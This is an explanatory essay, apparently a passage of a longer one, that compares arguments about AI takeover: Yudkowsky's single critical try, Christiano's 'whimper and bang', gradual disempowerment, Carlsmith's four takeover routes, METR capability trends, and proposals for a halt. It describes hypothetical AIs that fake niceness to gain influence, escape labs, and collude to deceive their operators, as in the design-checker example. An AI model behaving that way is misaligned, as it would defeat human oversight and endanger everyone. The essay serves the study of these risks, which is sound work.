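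The philosopher Will MacAskill also objected to the book's treatment of sudden capability growth, though he too expects AI progress to speed up greatly. His best guess is that once AI fully automates AI research, three to five years of progress at the current rate will happen in one year, and he gives a 10–20% chance to a much larger leap. Yet he has put the risk of AI takeover at only 1–10%. If the claim is that present work on alignment is insufficient, he asks how anyone can be so confident, since researchers may have help from nearly human-level AI and may be able to gain extra time.

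A former colleague of Yudkowsky and Soares remembered them arguing that a superintelligence built with current techniques in a world like today's would kill everyone, and that the world will still be much like today's when someone builds one. The second claim is plausible if takeoff is sudden. With a slow takeoff, weaker AI has time to change the world first, for instance by doing alignment research or strengthening defenses. The colleague doubted that Yudkowsky and Soares still rely on the second claim, but without it they need another reason to think these changes won't help enough.

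Slow takeoff therefore affects the odds at the crossing. In the invented example, if the extra time lowered the chance of failure from 50% to 30%, the risk over seventy years would also fall to 30%, but a single crossing would still decide the outcome. How much the extra time would help depends on how well lessons from weaker systems carry over to stronger ones.

### Dates, and the turn to a halt

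Yudkowsky and Soares say little about when the critical moment will come, though their argument puts great weight on it. On another page of the supplement, *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, they call the date a "hard call" that they don't pretend to be able to make. They write that it might take ten years, or a breakthrough might come tomorrow. They compare themselves to the physicist Leo Szilard, who warned the US government about nuclear weapons in 1939 but could not have told it that the first bomb would be ready to test in six years. They also note that other people's predictions have held up badly. In 2021, forecasters on the website Metaculus expected the first truly general AI in 2049, and within two years they had moved the date to 2033.

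MIRI goes slightly further in *Why expect smarter-than-human AI to be developed any time soon?*, which it wrote no earlier than October 2024. Superintelligence within two or five years would not surprise it, but a wait of more than twenty years would. Yudkowsky guesses that developers need between zero and two more innovations as important as the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's chatbots. MIRI's wide range is honest about the uncertainty, but it also means that events can hardly count against the forecast before the 2040s.

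MIRI concludes that governments must act before the timing is clear. This is a large change from the pivotal act of 2022, in which a developer would have used an aligned AI to stop everyone else. Yudkowsky was already despairing of technical success that spring. On April 1 he announced "death with dignity" as MIRI's new strategy, ostensibly as a joke (Kraus 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*). By 2025, he and Soares wanted an international halt. Their book proposes making it illegal to own more than eight of the most powerful GPUs of 2024 without international monitoring. Collier contrasts this limit with the tens of thousands used to train a leading model. Yudkowsky titled an April 2026 essay "Only Law Can Prevent Extinction".

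Christiano had recommended something closer to this in 2022. He thought restricting powerful computers through ordinary politics would be an unusual success by historical standards, but he gave it a much higher probability than Yudkowsky gave survival overall. Collier reports that mainstream AI safety organizations consider the eight-GPU rule impossible to implement and ruinous for the world economy.

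Advocates of a halt also have to address Yudkowsky's own item 4, where he wrote that if the powerful actors all hold back, they only delay the deadline, unless progress in both hardware and software stops across the whole Earth. In the invented example, a twenty-year halt would reduce the ten-year risk from 35% to zero, but the total risk would still be 50% if the crossing came eventually and the odds had not improved. This is why Yudkowsky wants to use the time to augment human intelligence. MacAskill worries that a poorly designed halt could make matters worse by stopping the leaders while others catch up, which would put more developers near the threshold when work resumed.

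### The pace in 2026

The time available may be shrinking. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the horizon doubled every four months in METR's original plot, a rate that would increase it eightfold in a year. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours, and that METR put Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, at about twelve hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, concluded that the abilities relevant to AI research were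 improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

These numbers are less exact than they look. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the data, allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The same proportional increase in the horizon also isn't always equally difficult. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

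Some AI abilities have lagged behind others. Newsroom America describes a test in which models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers, who judged none of the evaluations useful. If taking over the world requires good judgment in unfamiliar situations, models' time horizon on checkable tasks may overstate how close they are to being able to do it.

AI may also have begun to speed up its own development. In November 2026, METR published a heavily redacted study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. According to Newsroom America, the study found that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at the company. METR (2026) had criticized an earlier Anthropic risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI research would speed up substantially even before AI fully automated it.

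If the finding is right, it supports Christiano's fourth disagreement, because AI gradually became useful for improving AI and was accelerating research at a leading company while people could still study the effect. Collier similarly points out that AI has spent years between the intelligence of a village idiot and that of Einstein, a range Yudkowsky once predicted it would cross in almost no time. But a gradual start doesn't guarantee much time. If, at the old pace, the first AI that could greatly help with alignment would come two years before the first that could take over, doubling the pace would leave one year.

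The lack of a catastrophe so far is much weaker evidence. Yudkowsky expects people to survive failures below the threshold, and someone who thinks there is no threshold also expects them to survive, so survival barely distinguishes the two views. A smooth curve doesn't show which view is right either. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of a nuclear chain reaction, in which each neutron produces *k* new ones on average. If *k* is below one, a single neutron leads to an expected total of 1/(1 − *k*), which is 10 when *k* is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. Once *k* passes one, the expected total grows without limit, although *k* has changed only slightly.

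In the same example, the total climbs steeply as *k* approaches one, so a physicist who knows the formula can see the danger coming. AI researchers have no such formula. If METR's horizons were wrong by a factor of 2.3, the error would equal only about five months of progress at one doubling every four months. But nobody knows what horizon, if any, marks the point at which an AI could take over.

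## How the claim differs from gradual accounts of catastrophe

Several researchers share Yudkowsky's fear that people could permanently lose control to AI, but don't expect one system or one moment to decide it. They describe people losing control gradually over years, through many AI systems and many ordinary decisions. Most of them still think the loss would become irreversible at some stage, so they disagree with him mainly about whether the danger is concentrated at a threshold.

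### A whimper and a bang

Christiano gave an early gradual account in 2019, in *What failure looks like*. He describes two processes that could lead to catastrophe, which he calls "going out with a whimper" and "going out with a bang". He thinks catastrophe probably won't come from a malicious AI that surprises its creators and quickly overpowers everyone.

The whimper happens because trial and error works best on goals that people can measure. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. It can't use the same method to help Bob decide whether he should vote for her, because nobody can quickly score the result. Christiano expects AI to widen this gap throughout society. A police force that uses AI to reduce reported crime could end up suppressing complaints, and advisers could trick investors into thinking their money is doing what they wanted.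 For a while people would notice such problems and choose better measures, but eventually they would need AI for that too. Countries that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily. Since people would still be getting richer, informed observers could reasonably disagree about whether anything was wrong, and most people might never agree at any one moment that they were losing control.

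The bang comes from AI systems that seek influence. Such a system has a reason to do well in training, because that is how it gains influence, and to seem nice if developers favor systems that seem nice. For years these systems would mostly make themselves useful, with occasional visible failures, such as an automated company that disappears with the money. Eventually society would depend on so many of them that it could not recover if they failed together. They would then have less reason to behave well, and a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack could start a cascade of failures.

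The bang therefore has a point of no return. People could easily miss it, because it depends on whether they could recover from a failure that has not happened yet. Christiano adds that people who handle small failures well may never get a medium-sized one as a warning. The whimper can also become irreversible, but without an attack. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano imagined people delegating their work to 100 billion AI workers. By then people would have no other way to get the work done, and the AIs could stop them from taking the work back.

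Christiano's second disagreement in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* disputes Yudkowsky's nanotechnology scenario. He accepts that one failure could rapidly lead to doom if somebody were magically handed an extraordinarily powerful AI and failed to align it. But he thinks that before any AI can overpower humanity with nanotechnology, other AI systems will either have killed people in more boring ways or have radically advanced human research.

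If a weaker AI kills everyone with more ordinary weapons, humanity has still failed a critical try, only earlier than Yudkowsky imagined. If AI has transformed research, people will face the stronger system with better science and perhaps better defenses, which is a reason for hope. But they may not have long to use these advantages. Christiano thinks less than a year probably separates a world where AI works only in research from one where it controls everything, including killer robots. He also says that with a fast enough takeoff, the problems he described in 2019 would play out inside a single AI laboratory, and failure would look more like the sudden takeover he had called unlikely.

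### Collapse and disempowerment

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes a "decisive" hypothesis from an "accumulative" one. On the decisive hypothesis, an abrupt, large-scale event causes extinction or a decline from which humanity can't recover. On the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse. The hazard rate rises over years, much as greenhouse gases build up from emissions that each seem minor.

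Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake media have destroyed trust, and governments watch everyone. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off power across three continents. Markets crash, people who no longer believe official information riot, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. Everyone would notice the blackout but might not know that society had become too weak to recover from it. Kasirzadeh wants researchers to look for early warning signs of that weakness, but says it is still an open question how to identify them.

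She considers the objection that civilizations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She answers that the modern world is far more interconnected, as COVID-19 showed when it spread from one region and disrupted economies everywhere. This explains how a collapse could become global, but not why the survivors could never rebuild. Yudkowsky's argument is stronger here because in his scenario no one survives.

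*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a catastrophe that can happen gradually and without an AI that wants power. It argues that economies and governments serve people largely because they need people. Labor has earned about 60% of US GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, so businesses have to pay workers and please customers. Governments need taxpayers, and even a dictator needs soldiers, who might refuse an order. If AI did the work, generated the tax revenue and ran the security forces, these reasons for looking after people would largely disappear. Strikes and protests would also lose much of their force.

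Competition would push everyone in this direction. Companies that insisted on close human oversight would lose business to companies that didn't, and countries would face similar pressure from their rivals. Some remedies would only move the problem elsewhere. For example, a government could tax AI profits to support people who lost their jobs, but those people would then depend on a government that no longer needed them. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to oil states, which can be less responsive to their citizens because they don't rely on taxing them.

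Every AI in this account could be doing what its owner asked. Kulveit and colleagues therefore say that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions is not enough. On their account, humanity could pass Yudkowsky's first critical try and still lose control later. They think the loss could become effectively irreversible, but they leave the location of any tipping point to future research. People might not notice the loss, because the economy could grow quickly and make them richer while their influence shrank. They might struggle to afford land, energy and other necessities only later.

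A gradual loss of control can still be fast. Kulveit and colleagues quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who gives a 50% chance that humanity will gradually cede control to AGI in a way that leads to extinction. He puts most of that probability between 2030 and 2040, with the last humans dying between 2040 and 2050.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kasirzadeh, like Kulveit and colleagues, describes societies sliding toward catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He says that feedback in these accounts only makes the danger worse, whereas people have often resisted technologies or changed how they were used. This is only partly fair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do ask why people wouldn't notice and stop the process. They answer that those who resist will lose out to those who don't. That is plausible for a company or country acting alone, but less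 so for a mass movement that wins laws binding all competitors.

Jedlička allows that resistance might not make people safe. He thinks anticipation of very advanced AI could cause a sudden break in society, perhaps including major conflict, before the AI arrives. Such a conflict might halt the drift toward disempowerment, or it might be the war that starts Christiano's cascade.

### When several AIs share the power

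A critical try can exist even if no single AI is dominant. Carlsmith distinguishes four ways in which AIs could have a decisive strategic advantage:

- One AI could take over alone, like the one in Yudkowsky's scenario that orders proteins by email and has someone mix them.
- Several AIs could take over by coordinating. A company might use one AI to guard its network against another, for example, and the two might join forces.
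- Several AIs could take over by seizing power separately within a short time. A war might give many of them the same opportunity at once, or one AI's open rebellion might encourage others.
- Several AIs could take over by seizing power separately over a long time. One might escape from a laboratory and spread across servers in one country, and another might do the same elsewhere six months later without knowing about the first.

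All four include a first critical try in Carlsmith's sense, but they differ in how much has to go wrong for a catastrophe. One bad choice by a single dominant AI is enough, while escapes months apart give people time to contain each one before the next.

Carlsmith thinks people can prevent any one AI from gaining this advantage, and should try to, by keeping the rest of the world strong enough to resist it. But they would probably need other powerful AIs to do so, and those AIs might then be able to take over together, which he considers harder to avoid. People could limit how AIs communicate, or rely more on tools that don't act as agents, but he expects that some group of AIs will eventually be able to coordinate a takeover if development continues unabated. Takeover by AIs acting separately within a short time is harder still to rule out, since they would not need to communicate. He thinks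 separate action over a longer period is easier to prevent than this. The disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe falls outside all four cases, because it doesn't require any AI to seek power.

In item 34 of his 2022 list, Yudkowsky predicts that twenty superintelligences with different goals would cooperate with one another but not with humanity. He argues that people couldn't take part in their agreements, partly because people can't reason reliably about a superintelligence's code.

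In item 35's example, one AI designs a nanosystem and another checks the design for the human operators. The designer secretly wants to make staples, and the checker secretly wants to make paperclips. The designer commits to sharing half the universe with any checker that approves the design. If the checker can verify this commitment, both AIs gain more by deceiving the operators than by doing their jobs.

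In a footnote to *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, Yudkowsky explains why he doesn't expect such AIs to spare people out of respect for existing laws. He expects the AIs to negotiate a nearly "Pareto-optimal" deal, one that leaves almost no way to make any of them better off without making another worse off. The Earth and its sunlight are resources, so if none of the AIs cared about humans, they could all do better by taking these resources than by leaving them to humans.

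This argument assumes that nobody knows how to align any of the superintelligences. If even one cared about people and had enough bargaining power, the deal might include human survival. The example in item 35 also assumes that the AIs can verify one another's commitments, which Yudkowsky says human-level intelligences can't do. So it doesn't rule out Carlsmith's suggestion that preventing coordination could be an important defense against AIs only somewhat smarter than people.

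Yudkowsky is right that relying on rival AIs would also be one irreversible bet. But if that bet fails only when many AIs turn against people together, its odds could be much better than those of a bet on one AI. How much better depends on whether the AIs share flaws, as they might if developers trained them in similar ways.

### A series of critical tries

In a comment on the essay, Sam Marks proposed a model that includes both a threshold and a gradual buildup. He thinks each level of AI capability carries some chance of an irrecoverable catastrophe. People can lower that chance by preparing with weaker AIs, for instance by studying how to control them, strengthening the world's defenses and getting them to do useful alignment research. This repeats for a limited number of rounds, until either a catastrophe occurs or people hand over to AIs that can properly handle what comes next.

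Marks gives no numbers, so the table uses invented ones to show how much depends on the trend. It assumes ten rounds, and each percentage is the chance of catastrophe in a round if people have survived all the earlier ones.

| Risk in each round | Total over the first six rounds | Total over all ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 5% every time | about 26% | about 40% |
| 5% at first, then half as much each time | about 10% | about 10% |
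| 0.1% at first, then twice as much each time | about 6% | about 72% |

If the risk halves each time, preparation is working well and nearly all the danger comes early. If it doubles, preparation is not keeping up with growing capability, and the pattern looks more like Yudkowsky's forecast. But people would probably survive the first six rounds in both cases, with a chance of about 90% if the risk was halving and 94% if it was doubling. A good safety record would therefore barely help them tell which case they were in, even though the last four rounds would carry almost no risk if it was halving and about a 70% risk if it was doubling. To tell, they would need evidence about why the earlier systems had been safe.

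The rounds may also affect one another. A commenter suggested that people can often try again after a failure but can't undo its effects, like startup founders who have spent their capital and damaged their reputation with investors. This resembles Kasirzadeh's account, since each survivable failure could leave society less able to survive the next.

Surviving the first superintelligence might not end the series. Another commenter argued that AI would keep improving long afterward, through many changes of design and with little human involvement. The commenter wrote that building one AI that loves us is much easier than ensuring that a swarm of competing AIs only ever builds loving successors. Kokotajlo expects the series to end once very capable AIs find a way to align every later generation. In several war games at the AI Futures Project, slightly superhuman AIs warned their companies'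 chief executives that they couldn't reliably align the next generation. The executives overruled them because competitors were racing ahead. War games are weak evidence about what real executives would do, but they show how an aligned AI could fail to protect people if they ignored its advice.

Greenblatt pointed out that handing safety work to AIs makes it unclear what counts as the first critical try. It could be the whole handover, the first time the AIs could take over if they all conspired, or the launch of the superintelligence they eventually build. He thinks most of the difficulty lies in handing over to AIs that will do the work well, without an earlier takeover.

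### Warnings and precautions

If Yudkowsky is right, people may see few clear warnings before some system is able to overpower humanity. Labor could still be earning close to 60% of GDP when everyone died, whereas Kulveit and colleagues would expect its share to fall first. They propose tracking labor's share, along with AI's share of GDP, the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and the complexity of new laws. These measures could help detect a gradual loss of human influence, but they would be little help in predicting whether an AI was about to escape from a laboratory.

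Christiano expects more visible trouble than Yudkowsky does, but he thinks there probably won't be a strong consensus that catastrophically risky AI exists until it already poses a meaningful existential risk each year. He is also unsure that people would respond well. In 2019 he gave even odds that humanity would rise to a new challenge with very large stakes, and COVID-19 made him less confident.

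The accounts therefore recommend different precautions. Yudkowsky wants to halt development before anyone reaches the threshold, while Marks puts more weight on preparing with weaker systems. Christiano thinks preventing the bang may require a large and expensive effort to depend less on machines that could fail together. Kasirzadeh recommends international control of the most advanced AI, similar to the control of nuclear weapons, and many separate bodies that watch for smaller harms and share what they find, as financial regulators do. Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, limiting what AIs can own and taxing the revenue they generate. They expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps and say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

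Some of these precautions could undermine others. Using many AIs to restrain one another makes it harder for any one to take over, but it makes people more dependent on AI. Better alignment lowers the risk at a critical try but gives companies more reason to replace human workers. A lasting international halt would reduce both dangers, but the more wealth and military power countries had to give up to maintain it, the more tempted they would be to cheat.
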